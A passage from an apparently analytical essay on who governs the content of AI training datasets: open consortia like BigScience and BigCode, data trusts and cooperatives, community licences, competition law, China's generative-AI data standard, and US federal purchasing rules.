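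Those speakers could see how each setting changed a sample of documents before choosing it. The settings they chose removed 5.2% of the Basque documents and 48.8% of the Bengali ones. They also wrote the word lists for their languages, and were told to target pornographic spam rather than sexual vocabulary in general. A post about contraception was probably more likely to be kept under these lists than under C4's, although nobody has compared them on the same text.

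Consensus seems to have been hardest to reach on personal data. Working groups disagreed about which kinds to remove from the OSCAR text, because crude rules that delete phone numbers can also delete dates and other numbers that a model learns from. They eventually agreed on a set of rules. Under the consensus process, the chairs were supposed to address the concerns of people who were directly affected or had relevant expertise before going ahead, but not everyone had to vote.

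Factors outside these discussions also limited the corpus. Laurençon and colleagues added OSCAR partly because the chosen sources supplied only about two-thirds of the text needed to make the best use of the available computing. The amount of web text therefore depended on the size of the computing grant as well as on participants' views of it. The corpus included a language only if enough of its speakers could give their time. Niger-Congo languages, a family that includes Swahili and Yoruba, make up about 0.03% of the corpus. Because of a software bug, the pipeline kept only computer code under the GPL, a licence that requires people who distribute modified versions to share them on the same terms.

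Formal authority was also less evenly spread than the working groups suggest. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) draws on interviews with developers from 14 open language-model projects. It reports that Hugging Face had 12 to 45 people working full-time on BigScience, that only Hugging Face dealt with the supercomputer's administrators, and that its chief scientific officer could make the final decision. Akiki and colleagues say that when waiting for consensus threatened a deadline, Hugging Face often solved the problem by assigning its own resources.

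Some participants wanted more central direction. An interviewee from EleutherAI called committees "very inefficient ways to reach consensus", and respondents to BigScience's closing survey commonly asked for more steering, though only 24 of the more than 1,200 people who had registered answered it. The organisers could trace direct contributions to the published results to 365 people, so the registration figure overstates how many helped to build the corpus.

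### How BigCode settled its list of licences

*The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, 2023) reports that BigCode had 675 participants from 62 countries by May 2023, about a third of them in the United States. Participants could join any open working group and propose new ones, which the steering committee had to approve. If a group could not agree, its leader tried to settle the matter, and the committee broke ties as a last resort. The committee had two leaders, one from ServiceNow and one from Hugging Face, and everyone on the original core team came from one of those two companies.

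ServiceNow set the project's main content rule, to collect permissively licensed code, before most participants joined. It spent several months before the public launch downloading code from GitHub, detecting licences and selecting repositories (project folders) with permissive ones. A permissive licence lets people reuse code with few conditions, usually including credit to the author. A copyleft licence, such as the GPL, also requires them to share derived software on the same terms. Working groups could still argue about how to apply the rule.

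BigCode accepted 18 licences for the first release of its dataset, in October 2022. After the experiments, someone pointed out that three of them (MPL, LGPL and EPL) were weak copyleft licences, which apply the sharing requirement more narrowly. *The Stack* (2022) acknowledges the mistake and estimates that the affected files made up less than 0.5% of the Python code. For the second release, five weeks later, the team removed the three licences and adopted the classification of the Blue Oak Council, a group of lawyers who rate software licences. The list grew to 193 licences (*The Stack*, 2022). An outside group therefore decided most individual cases, though BigCode chose that group.

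BigCode's explanation of its licence rule does not match its list of accepted licences. Hughes and colleagues say the project kept only licences without an attribution clause, because a model cannot reliably credit the programmers whose code it learned from. But the list includes the MIT and Apache 2.0 licences, which require people who redistribute code to keep its copyright notices. The dataset's terms of use also require users to follow attribution clauses. The list is therefore a more reliable guide than the explanation to the rule BigCode applied.

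The norm changed more substantially in 2024. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) describes a version that includes files with no licence as well as permissively licensed ones. It still excludes copyleft code, partly because the team was unsure how the community felt about training on it and partly because there was relatively little of it. This is odd, because copyleft authors have allowed reuse on certain conditions, while authors who attach no licence have given no general permission. BigCode had held interviews and workshops with 50 people in early 2023, and most were neutral or positive about training on their permissively licensed code, but this isn't evidence that authors of unlicensed code would agree.

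*Fresh Data for Coding Models* reports that Hugging Face kept this rule in its latest version, The Stack v3, which excludes files with non-permissive licences and keeps files for which the software detected no licence. Files whose licences the software misses are treated like files with no licence, so the software's accuracy also affects whose code is included.

### The AI Alliance, the Common Pile and European consortia

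The AI Alliance, a group of companies, universities and nonprofits that IBM and Meta launched in 2023, runs the Open Trusted Data Initiative, a catalogue of datasets that outsiders can contribute to. The Alliance's *How We Process Datasets* describes three tiers of dataset. A raw dataset must have a clear origin, an acceptable licence and files that match their description, but it may contain hate speech if a label warns users. Filtered datasets would have duplicates, personal information, detectable copyrighted material and "toxic content" removed, and structured datasets would be reformatted for training.

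Keeping the raw tier is useful because several teams could make different filtered versions of the same dataset. The AI Alliance also plans to record every step so that users can trace a file to its source. It describes the proposed checks but does not say who would apply them. It uses "toxic content" to cover both bias and hate speech, without giving a definition or a cut-off. Whoever writes the filter will have to supply the definition and the cut-off, and contributors could not tell from the published criteria whether a particular text would pass.

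*The Common Pile* project, led by EleutherAI, has a clearer standard for licences. Its team consulted legal experts and, according to *The Common Pile v0.1*, adopted the Open Knowledge Foundation's definition of an open licence. This definition allows some copyleft licences that BigCode would reject, such as the Share-Alike licences common for text. EleutherAI involves volunteers in many projects but does not promise them a vote. In the interviews for *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, its representative said that the core team for its two main software libraries welcomes input but that "we are the decision makers". The remark was not about datasets, but it is consistent with EleutherAI's approach of choosing a form of governance to suit each project.

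SpeakLeash, a Polish foundation, divides the work similarly. Its volunteers built tools for collecting data and gave more than 60,000 answers to surveys about toxic text, while the founders kept the critical decisions about training its Bielik models for themselves.

Grant-funded consortia usually agree by contract who has authority before the work starts. OpenGPT-X brought together ten German research centres, universities and companies to build a model for the EU's 24 official languages. The Fraunhofer IAIS research institute led the project, and the grant agreement divided the work, including data filtering, among the partners. OpenEuroLLM, a larger European project with EU funding, began in 2025 and is coordinated by Charles University in Prague. Partners in EU projects commonly sign a consortium agreement that covers voting and disputes. These agreements are usually private, so an outsider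 may know which partner filters the data without knowing how the others could overrule it.

A contract gives firmer rights than an open chat channel does, but only to the partners who sign it. A Maltese speaker who thought a filter was discarding good Maltese text could complain to a partner, as a volunteer could complain to BigCode, but neither could force a vote.

### Does open participation spread power?

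Open participation spreads some power. Bengali speakers decided what counted as acceptable Bengali web text in ROOTS, and an outsider's comment got three licences removed from The Stack. In both cases the participants knew something the organisers did not, and the organisers could easily make the change.

There is much less evidence that participation spreads power over a project's purpose, size or deadlines. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that organisations with computing power also control what gets built and evaluated. It suggests asking whether a consortium's participants can set the training objective or can only accept a coordinator's. By this test, BigScience and BigCode were both fairly centralised. Hugging Face staff and the supercomputer's operators had decided to train a very large language model before BigScience recruited its volunteers, and ServiceNow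 and Hugging Face wrote BigCode's scope into a contract.

Volunteers did much of BigCode's work, but two companies, ServiceNow and Hugging Face, led its steering committee. Hughes and colleagues estimate that the companies contributed the equivalent of six full-time employees and that volunteers put in at least as many hours. The companies also supplied the computers. ServiceNow trained the first model on 96 chips, and Hugging Face trained the second, StarCoder, on 512 chips of a more powerful type. Hugging Face also paid $39,000 for crowd workers to label personal information. If either company had withdrawn, the volunteers could have kept discussing the rules but could not easily have trained the model.

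Staff and hosting also matter after a project ends. BigScience's working groups wound down in 2022, while Hugging Face still hosted the corpus. Volunteers who wanted to change a rule after that had no committee to persuade. Hugging Face did not necessarily act against their wishes, and without its staff and servers there might have been no corpus to govern. But a consortium that wants to share control for longer than a year or two needs money for hosting and staff that does not come from a single member.

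### Copying a dataset as a check on power

A common reply to these worries is that anyone who dislikes a steward's rules can copy the dataset and filter it differently. The Common Pile did this with The Stack v2, without needing BigCode's permission or a seat on its steering committee. Common Pile's *Stack V2* describes how the team kept only openly licensed code and, where a repository had several licences, required all of them to be on the Blue Oak list.

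Making a copy is fairly cheap for an organisation. Hugging Face's *The Stack v3* offers the full corpus of 224 million GitHub repositories, more than 110 terabytes of code, in a compressed collection of about 53. At one gigabit per second, downloading it would take

53 × 8,000 ÷ 86,400 ≈ 4.9 days

where 53 × 8,000 is its size in gigabits and 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. Filtering costs more if it needs a model. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the 6,000 hours that Hugging Face spent scoring FineWeb for educational value would cost $12,000. Training is much more expensive. StarCoder's base model took 320,256 chip-hours, or about $640,000 at the same price. A university could probably afford to publish a competing version of a pool but not to train a large model on it.

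As with filtered web text, people who copy a dataset can filter it more strictly but cannot restore what its stewards left out. BigCode released 6.4 terabytes of The Stack and kept the original 102 terabytes for the project's stewards. The Stack v3 offers more, because its full version includes near-duplicates and the signals used for filtering, but it has only placeholders for excluded files.

Some groups that copy a dataset also keep rules they know to be imperfect. *MixtureVitae* (2025) describes a corpus that includes 26.6 billion tokens from the first version of The Stack. Its builders acknowledge that BigCode checked licences for whole repositories and so could miss a file with a different licence. They used the data anyway, because leaving it out would have made a strong open code model "nearly impossible". The right to copy was useful to them, but it did not provide a practical alternative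 to BigCode's judgement.

Copying also makes removal harder, as it did for LAION-5B. BigCode's terms require users to update their copies after the project removes someone's code, but by May 2023 people had downloaded The Stack 50,200 times. Publishing everything gives other developers more freedom to disagree with a steward's choices, but it also makes it harder for people to withdraw their work from every copy.

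On balance, copying is a useful check on stewards whose rules are too loose, if someone can pay for the new version and developers will use it. It is a weak check on rules that are too strict, and it does little for people outside AI development. For example, if a filter removed a woman's post about her health, the right to download the corpus would not help her.

### When rivals agree on exclusions

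Members of a consortium are often commercial rivals, and competition law limits what rivals may agree. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements that restrict competition, unless their benefits meet certain conditions. Both rules apply only to agreements or other forms of coordination. Five developers who independently choose the same public word list break neither rule, even though the effect on their models may be the same as if they had chosen it together.

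American courts have long been suspicious of joint refusals to deal. In 1941 the Supreme Court ruled against dressmakers who had agreed not to supply shops that sold copies of their designs, and it rejected the copying as an excuse. AI developers who agreed to boycott any data supplier that also sold scraped text might face a similar objection, even if they had good reasons. But courts do not automatically condemn every exclusion. In a 1985 case about a cooperative's expulsion of a member, the Supreme Court asked whether the group had market power or controlled something that rivals needed to compete. By that reasoning, excluding a competitor from a data pool is legally riskier if the competitor cannot get similar data elsewhere.

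When anyone can join a consortium and vote, a company with enough money can recruit enough members to control the result. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to join a standards association and vote against allowing plastic conduit in its code. They won by four votes. One of the steel companies was sued, and in 1988 the Supreme Court refused to shield it from liability. A data consortium with open voting would need some protection against this, such as one vote per organisation.

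European law also treats agreements on a minimum standard differently from agreements on a maximum. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel emissions beyond what the law required. Under this precedent, developers would face little risk if they agreed that everyone would remove at least the images on a child-abuse hash list. The risk would be much greater if they agreed that nobody would filter more carefully than the common standard, or that nobody would pay newspapers for their archives.

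Under the Commission's guidance on cooperation between competitors, a joint standard does not normally restrict competition if anyone can take part in setting it, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to follow it and everyone can get access to it on fair terms. A public list of licences that members are free to ignore, like BigCode's, comes close to meeting these conditions, but a secret list of banned suppliers that members must follow does not. US law also makes courts weigh the benefits of joint research, and ventures that notify the government in advance face smaller damages if they lose. These rules come from other industries, so it is uncertain how a court would apply them to a training-data filter.

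Competition law protects markets, so it is a poor remedy for most people whose writing a filter excludes. A publisher that lost sales because of a boycott could sue, but speakers of a dialect who had never tried to sell their posts usually could not, even if every developer had agreed to exclude those posts. Some of the arrangements that Douek calls content cartels may therefore be legal.

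## Data trusts, cooperatives and community control

When a filter removes people's writing, they usually have no seat in a consortium and no claim under competition law. A data trust would give them a representative with a legal duty to put their interests first. Advocates developed the idea mainly for personal data, such as medical records, and it is less suited to the text used to train language models.

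### How a data trust works

A trust is a legal relationship in which a trustee manages a right for the benefit of others, called beneficiaries. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Legal mechanisms for data stewardship* (2021) traces trusts to medieval England, where landowners leaving for the Crusades transferred their estates to caretakers. When some returned to find their ownership disputed, the courts of chancery sided with them. To create a trust today, the founders must make their intention clear, define what the trust holds and specify who benefits.

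Delacroix and Lawrence (2019), in *Bottom-up data Trusts*, propose trusts whose beneficiaries are usually the same people who place their data rights in them. These rights come from data protection laws such as the EU's GDPR, and include getting a copy of one's personal data, moving it to another service and, in some circumstances, having it erased. Suppose the woman who posted about contraceptive side effects joins such a trust, and her post identifies her. A developer that wanted members' posts would negotiate with the trustee, who might allow their use for medical research but not for chatbots. The trustee would also check that the developer kept to the agreement, and could demand erasure if it didn't.

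The trustee owes the members undivided loyalty, a stricter duty than the reasonable care negligence law requires. Trustees can take a fee, but they can't otherwise profit from the trust or let their own interests conflict with the members'. If members sue, the trustee has to show that it acted properly. Delacroix and Lawrence reject a proposal by the legal scholar Jack Balkin to give online companies similar duties towards their users, because a company cannot be wholly loyal to both its users and its shareholders.

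Members' control depends on the trust's founding document, which can require trustees to consult members continuously or leave most decisions to the trustees. The document can also specify who appoints and dismisses trustees, and a court can remove a trustee who breaks its terms. Delacroix and Lawrence want many trusts with different terms so that a dissatisfied member could move to another.

Lawyers have disagreed about whether a trust can hold data. Legal advisers to three early pilots thought it could not, because data is not property. Delacroix and Lawrence reply that a trust holds rights, even when the asset is land, and that people have rights over their data. Their argument seems convincing, but when they wrote, the GDPR did not let people authorise someone else to exercise their rights of access, portability and erasure. The Ada Lovelace Institute describes a possible workaround,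 in which members keep these rights but declare that they hold them on trust for the trustee.

For training data, the larger problem is that these rights can help remove personal data from a pool but do not oblige anyone to keep it there. A trustee could not use them to stop a quality classifier from discarding the woman's post. The trustee could ask for a less strict filter as a condition of access, but the developer would agree only if it wanted the members' data enough.

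### Cooperatives, marketplaces and open licences

| Arrangement | Who decides how others use the data | What a dissatisfied contributor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Data trust | Trustees, within the founding document | Go to court or move to another trust |
| Cooperative | Members, or a board they elect | Vote, stand for the board or leave |
| Marketplace | Whoever offers the dataset | Change the terms for future users, if they control the dataset |
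| Open licence | The rights holder, once and in advance | Very little after people have made copies |

*Data Cooperatives* (Mendonça, Di Marzo and Abdennadher, 2025) defines a cooperative by its members' ownership and democratic control. In one example, Driver's Seat, ride-hailing and delivery drivers in the United States pooled data about their work. The Aapti Institute and the Open Data Institute (2021) report in *Enabling data sharing for social benefit through data trusts* that drivers held at least 51% of the board seats and were entitled to at least 51% of the profits. The board approved every sale of data, and the buyers were public bodies such as transport agencies. A driver who disliked a sale could withdraw consent or vote for different board members, but could not decide alone whether the sale went ahead.

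### Many trusts or one national trust

*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) proposes a single national public trust. The trust would collect web text itself, perhaps starting from Common Crawl, and take in crowd workers' ratings of models' answers. Companies building commercial models would license both from the trust and pay it a share of their revenue. The money could go to funds for people whose work the models use, such as artists.

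This trust would control the corpus, so it could set content norms directly. Chan and colleagues propose that a diverse panel of experts, with explicit representation of marginalised communities, make or supervise decisions about what to exclude. Where possible, the trust would store dangerous material separately instead of deleting it, since a developer may need violent images to train a filter to detect them. The trust would also record its reasons for every significant decision.

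Contributors would have little direct say in those decisions. The trustees would act for the public and report to the legislature, but Chan and colleagues leave most governance details for later. People on sites that prohibit scraping could choose whether to join, and anyone could ask the trust to have their personal data removed from every commercial model that used it. The proposal is much more specific about how contributors would share the revenue than about how they could challenge the panel.

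Delacroix and Lawrence's proposal would give contributors more choice. Each person could pick among trusts, one of which might favour public research, another financial returns and a third the lowest possible risk. Members could influence who uses their data, for what purpose and at what price. They would still influence content mostly by withholding data. Robots.txt lets a site's operator do this, while a trust would let the people who wrote the posts do it.

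A single national panel could also repeat on a larger scale the problem Douek saw in content cartels, because one mistaken exclusion would affect every company using the trust. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could press the trust to remove politically inconvenient facts. They suggest making the trust as independent as a central bank and funding it partly from royalties. Having many trusts would reduce this danger, but each would have less bargaining power.

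The national trust would also have to stop companies from secretly training on other data. Chan and colleagues suggest hiding pairs of prompts and responses in the corpus. If a finished model gives the expected responses, its developer probably used the trust's data. To show that it used nothing else, the developer would hand over copies of the model saved at different stages of training. The trust would then repeat some of the training between those copies and check that its own data produced the same changes. Finally, it would compare the model customers use with the one it had checked.

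None of these checks is reliable yet. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear whether anyone can hide such pairs well enough, and nobody has proved that repeating only some of the steps would catch cheating. If a developer runs the model on its own computers and shows nobody the final version, the trust can do very little.

### The Choral Data Trust

The artists Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst composed a songbook for training AI models and recorded 15 British community choirs singing it. They worked with researchers and engineers to train models on the recordings for an exhibition at London's Serpentine gallery in 2024. *My Voice, Your Voice, Our Voice* (Ding, Jäger and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to let the hundreds of singers govern the dataset together. An independent data steward held online meetings to explain the training, then surveyed the singers.

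Only 4% of respondents were uncomfortable with the two artists making a model for the exhibition, but more than 25% were uncomfortable with people outside the project training on the recordings. Most opt-out signals allow only a yes or no, which would have hidden this difference. More than 92% were interested in credit for their choir and 34% in credit for themselves.

The singers also voted on statements about licensing through Polis, a tool that groups voters with similar opinions. Polis sorted the 37 voters into three groups. One was fairly permissive, and the other two opposed public sharing and commercial use. About 90% agreed to share the data with users who follow the licence, and about 80% accepted non-commercial use if users credited the choirs and released their own work on the same terms. Ding and colleagues conclude that a Creative Commons licence with those conditions would suit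 the group. But such a licence lets anyone who has the data pass it on, which would come close to the public sharing that two of the groups opposed.

The project turned these preferences into contracts. A Serpentine company acts as intermediary. Its agreement with the singers is based on performers' legal rights and covers permitted uses, security, credit and payment. Soloists, whose voices can identify them, can also authorise the company to exercise their data protection rights. The contracts give the singers more than a survey would, but the intermediary belongs to the gallery that commissioned the exhibition. A trustee with a duty of undivided loyalty would have to avoid that kind of conflict of interest.

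The singers chose who could use the recordings and on what terms, but the artists had already decided what the choirs would sing. It is also uncertain how well 37 voters represent hundreds of singers, even though the project's staff travelled to meet every choir.

### Common Voice and community licences

More than half a million people have contributed to Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of recorded speech in hundreds of languages. The project dedicated the recordings to the public domain, so contributors couldn't limit them to particular uses. In *Mozilla Data Collective seeks to build AI's data economy around trust*, Gillin (2026) reports that as generative AI grew, it led some communities to ask who benefits from this openness. Some still preferred fully open licences, while others wanted more control or payment.

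Mozilla Data Collective, which launched in November 2025, offers licences that let a community share a dataset openly, require credit, allow only education or research, limit use to certain places or ask for money. These licences cover access to a finished dataset, but not what goes into it or what happens when members of the community disagree about the terms. Each dataset's owner has to settle those matters before uploading it, and the platform's managers still decide which datasets to host.

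Indigenous data movements hold that a people should collectively govern data about itself, which individual consent cannot achieve. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* cites the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics). Researchers wrote them to complement the FAIR principles, which are meant to make data easy to find, access, combine and reuse but don't address who makes decisions about the data. Under CARE, a completely open corpus could still violate a community's authority.

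In New Zealand, the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media collected recordings of the Māori language to build speech technology, and wrote its own Kaitiakitanga licence, named after the Māori principle of guardianship. Te Hiku acts as the data's guardian rather than its owner, and aims to ensure that Māori people benefit from the data. This arrangement protects a community better than a public-domain release, as long as the guardian keeps the data. It also gives the guardian a lot of power over speakers who might have chosen differently.

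### What existing projects lack

The Aapti Institute and the Open Data Institute surveyed 45 people in 2021, of whom 22 ran or were building data stewardship projects and 23 were experts on the subject. Nearly three-quarters worked in Europe. The survey listed six functions of a data trust:

- pooling data
- letting people set the terms of use
- negotiating with users
- appointing expert trustees
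- binding those trustees to act for members
- guarding against misuse

On average, the practitioners said that their projects performed between four and five of these. Expert trustees were the rarest.

Seven practitioners said their projects did all six, but the researchers could not confirm that any of the projects was a working trust. One respondent had not named the project, two projects had not started, two built technology for others and one did not call itself a trust. That left Worker Info Exchange, which helps gig workers get data about their work, but the researchers could not establish that it had trustees with a duty to members. Only one respondent mentioned looking into trust law.

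Half of the projects had 1,000 members or fewer, and most depended on grants, public money or investors. The survey is small and five years old, and many projects handled health, travel or other personal data that has little to do with language models. It is still useful evidence that people find it much easier to build a platform for pooling data than to appoint and pay an independent trustee.

### Ostrom's principles for a lasting commons

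The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied irrigation systems, fisheries, forests and pastures that communities had managed for generations, some for centuries, without private ownership or state control. In 1990 she published eight principles that the long-lasting arrangements tended to share. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* uses them to compare ways of sharing data, computing power and models. The table applies them to the choral project and to LAION-5B, the list of image links that LAION withdrew after researchers found abuse images.

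| Principle | Choral Data Trust | LAION-5B in its original form |
|---|---|---|
| It is clear what people share and who belongs | Yes: recordings by 15 choirs | Only the dataset had clear limits, since anyone could use it |
| Rules suit local conditions, and people who benefit also contribute | Partly: users must meet terms on credit and payment | No: users owed the people in the images nothing |
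| Most people affected can help change the rules | Partly: singers vote, but the intermediary negotiates | No: LAION's staff chose the filters |
| Monitors answer to the members | Partly: the gallery's company enforces the terms | No: outside researchers found the illegal images |
| Penalties start small and increase | No graduated scale, only contract enforcement | No: LAION could only urge people to delete copies |
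| Members can settle disputes quickly and cheaply | Partly: choirs can contact the data steward | No: one report waited seven months for a reply |
| The state recognises the group's right to organise | Yes: through contracts and performers' rights | Yes for LAION, but the people in the images had no organisation |
| Large systems have several connected layers of governance | Partly: singers belong to choirs | No: archive, dataset and host had no joint system |

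The choral project does better on almost every principle, partly because its members are easy to identify. The people affected by a web corpus include almost everyone who has posted online, so no steward could bring them all together. Common Voice falls in between, since its contributors chose to take part but anyone can use the dataset.

Ostrom's principles are also hard to apply to data because copying a corpus takes nothing from anyone, while a farmer who takes too much water leaves less for the others. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* answers that cleaning, hosting and defending a dataset use up labour and money, so a pool can decay if people take from it without contributing. This is a good reason to share the work and expense of maintenance. Penalties remain a problem, because a farmer needs water again next season, but a developer with a copy may never need to come back.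 The principles also come from institutions that had already lasted a long time, so a two-year-old project could meet all eight and still run out of money.

### Why developers might not bargain

Mozilla Foundation's *Part I* explores how data stewardship projects may fail, including by attracting too few users and by lacking the power to achieve their goals. For general web text, these problems are closely linked. If each member of a trust had written 100,000 tokens online, a trust with 1,000 members would control 100 million tokens, less than a thousandth of 1% of FineWeb. Even a million members would control only about 0.7%, so a developer could refuse the trust's terms and lose very little data.

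Small pools have much more power when the data is scarce. A few hundred hours of speech in a minority language may be a large share of the recordings a developer could get, and few studios have multi-microphone recordings of 15 choirs. Trusts and cooperatives are therefore most promising for languages, specialised professions and recorded performance. Even then, developers can look for substitutes. Chan and colleagues warned in 2023 that model-generated text could weaken a trust's position, and developers now use synthetic data routinely.

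Low participation is hard to fix without giving up some of the consent that justifies a trust. Delacroix and Lawrence worry that only people who already understand data would join. They consider assigning everyone else to a publicly funded default trust, as some countries do with pensions, but warn that this would be paternalistic and that members would need an easy way to leave. Chan and colleagues suggest that a government could require companies to transfer their users' data to the national trust. That would give the trust enough data to bargain with, but many people would be in it without having chosen to join.

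Members of a data trust will sometimes want incompatible things. In a trust for speakers of a dialect, some might want the corpus to include reclaimed slurs so that models understand them, while others find the same text demeaning. The trustee owes undivided loyalty to all the members, and that duty doesn't determine which group should prevail. If the trust handles several datasets, it could offer one version with the slurs and one without, but developers would then choose between them. Leaving for another trust helps only if one offers better terms, and a leaver's data may be difficult to separate from everyone else's. For example, a forum thread contains replies and quotations from many people, and a family's genetic data reveals facts about relatives who never joined.

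Timing is also a problem for trusts, because many developers already have copies of the public web. A new trust could offer them mainly recent text, private material and legal permission. Legal permission may be attractive, because most web pages carry no licence and developers are facing many copyright lawsuits. Chan and colleagues propose a law allowing the national trust to license such pages. The law might also forbid commercial training on scraped text without the trust's approval. Without such a law, a trust for ordinary web text would have little to bargain with. Developers could still avoid the law by training their models in another country.

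## How governments set content rules

Governments can give data trusts more bargaining power and make developers disclose their training data, but they can also shape the data themselves. China limits what the data may contain. The United States sets conditions on the models that federal agencies buy. The European Union and South Korea publish datasets or pay others to build them.

| Method | What the state decides | Who judges particular texts |
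|---|---|---|
| Rules on content (China) | Forbidden categories and how much of them a source may contain | Developers, subject to official checks |
| Conditions on purchase (United States) | How a model must behave before agencies will buy it | Developers |
| Public supply (EU, South Korea) | Which datasets to fund or release | Public agencies and the consortia they fund |

### China's limits on unlawful material

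China's main rules are in a national standard for generative AI services, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025 and covers anyone who offers such a service to the public. The "GB/T" in its number marks it as a recommendation, but Tech Jacks Solutions notes that these standards become binding in practice when regulators cite them in enforcement.

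Developers must check a random sample from each source before they collect its data, and another sample afterwards. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", they may not use the source. The term covers 29 risks:

| Group | Risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion of state power, harming the national image, promoting pornography |
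| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender or age |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing copyright, disclosing trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy |

Suppose a developer wants 100,000 posts from a health forum, including the one about contraceptive side effects. The standard allows checks by keyword, by classifier or by hand. The developer samples 1,000 posts and finds that 62 contain a word from its list of pornographic terms:

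62 ÷ 1,000 = 6.2%

That is over the limit, so the developer must refuse the whole forum, including about 94,000 posts that contain none of the words. If staff read the 62 posts and decide that 32 are ordinary medical questions, the share falls to 30 in 1,000, or 3%, and the developer may collect the forum. The result also depends on chance, and the standard sets no sample size for this check. If 4% of the forum's posts were unacceptable, a sample of 100 would exceed the limit about 21% of the time, and a sample of 1,000 about 5% of the time.

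The developer must then filter all the collected data. If 3,000 of the posts are unacceptable and the filter removes 2,400 of them along with 1,000 harmless ones, 96,600 posts remain, of which 600 (0.6%) are unacceptable. An appendix of reference methods describes a test of the result in which someone reads at least 4,000 randomly chosen items. At least 96% must pass, so no more than 160 of 4,000 may fail. Software also checks at least 10% of the data, with a required pass rate of 98%. These tests cover all the text together, so the sample that someone reads would include few of the forum's posts.

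The 5% limit is easier on shared pools than on a developer's own crawl, because an open dataset counts as one source however many websites it contains. Suppose one website supplies 2% of a dataset's pages, and 30% of that website's pages are unacceptable, compared with 1% of the rest. The share for the whole dataset is

0.02 × 30% + 0.98 × 1% = 1.58%

A developer could therefore use the dataset, although it could not collect the same website directly. It would still have to filter the pages.

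Critics of Western developers would welcome some of the other requirements. Developers may not collect pages whose operators have refused crawlers through robots.txt, and need people's consent to train on their personal information. Others favour domestic text. If developers use data from outside mainland China, which includes data from Hong Kong and Taiwan, they must combine it "reasonably" with domestic data.

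The standard's appendix calls for at least 500 test questions that a model should answer, on subjects including China's political system, history and national heroes. A model trained on no text about these subjects would probably do badly. The standard therefore pushes developers to keep acceptable accounts of politics and remove unacceptable ones, instead of deleting everything political. This takes much more judgement than filtering with a word list.

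The state and companies each make part of that judgement. The 41 organisations that drafted the standard include Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, several universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Developers write their own keyword lists, which should have at least 10,000 entries and be updated weekly, according to the appendix. They also train the people who label safety data, and a second person must approve each label. These annotators have to follow rules based on the official risks, whereas the raters in PRISM gave their own opinions.

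A companion standard deals specifically with pretraining and fine-tuning data. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the draft as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024) but had found no public copy of the final version. According to CSET, the draft's definition of safety includes censoring text that criticises Communist Party rule or portrays China unflatteringly. CSET doubts that China can enforce the stricter parts of the main standard, such as those on personal information and copyright, while its AI companies compete so intensely.

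China also has state-backed corpora. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute with government support, published one called Chinese Corpora Internet, drawn from mainland websites that the academy and its partners considered trustworthy. State text can also enter training data without a state-backed corpus, because other websites copy state-coordinated news, as Waight and colleagues found.

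### American conditions on purchase

In July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), which tells agencies to buy only language models "developed in accordance with" two principles. Truth-seeking means a model answers factual questions accurately and acknowledges uncertainty. Ideological neutrality means developers do not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's outputs, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The only example of an ideological dogma that the order names is diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), under which it lists critical race theory, unconscious bias and systemic racism.

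Both principles concern what the model writes, although the phrase "developed in accordance with" sounds like a rule about training. A developer could train on any amount of partisan text and still comply if the finished model gave neutral answers. Developers that build in ideological judgements can disclose them by publishing the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives), specifications or test results.

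The later guidance to agencies confirms this reading. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, requires agencies to ask vendors for four things:

- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which summarises how the developer built and tested the product
- resources for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

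Agencies may ask about pretraining and post-training, but they should ask only about steps directly relevant to the principles, such as those that affect factual accuracy. They may also ask what a developer changed to comply with another government's regulations. Vought, who directs the White House budget office, repeats the neutrality principle but leaves out the order's words "such as DEI". The guidance does not bind national security systems, and it expires in December 2027 unless the office renews it. The Department of Energy (2026) had instructions for applying it to new contracts by May 2026.

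The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the federal government, published a draft contract clause for comment in June 2026. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), of the law firm Holland & Knight, explain that the draft's duties would have applied to model developers with no federal contract. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, asked GSA to require only "commercially reasonable efforts" towards neutrality. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to the draft, according to the FedScoop reporter Will (2026) in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*.

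Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the final version of the General Services Administration's AI contract clause barely mentions "unbiased AI principles" and no longer bans developers from embedding partisan judgements. Since 19 October 2026, the clause has required "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure" a model to answer factual questions accurately and objectively. The requirement therefore covers training, but compliance still depends on how the model answers, not on which texts it learned from.

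One provision of the GSA's AI contract clause does concern datasets. Contractors need not impose the clause's foreign-control restrictions on suppliers of a "fully open" model. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that such a model must have public training, validation and testing data as well as public code and parameters, so public parameters alone are not enough. The exemption gives developers a small incentive to publish their data, regardless of what the data contains.

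The order's main effect on training data will probably be indirect. A vendor whose model gave partisan answers could change the model's system prompt or post-training much more cheaply than it could rebuild a web corpus. Liu and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments suggest that this would work. Federal purchasing is therefore more likely to change a shared set of ratings than a shared web archive.

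### Public supply in Europe and South Korea

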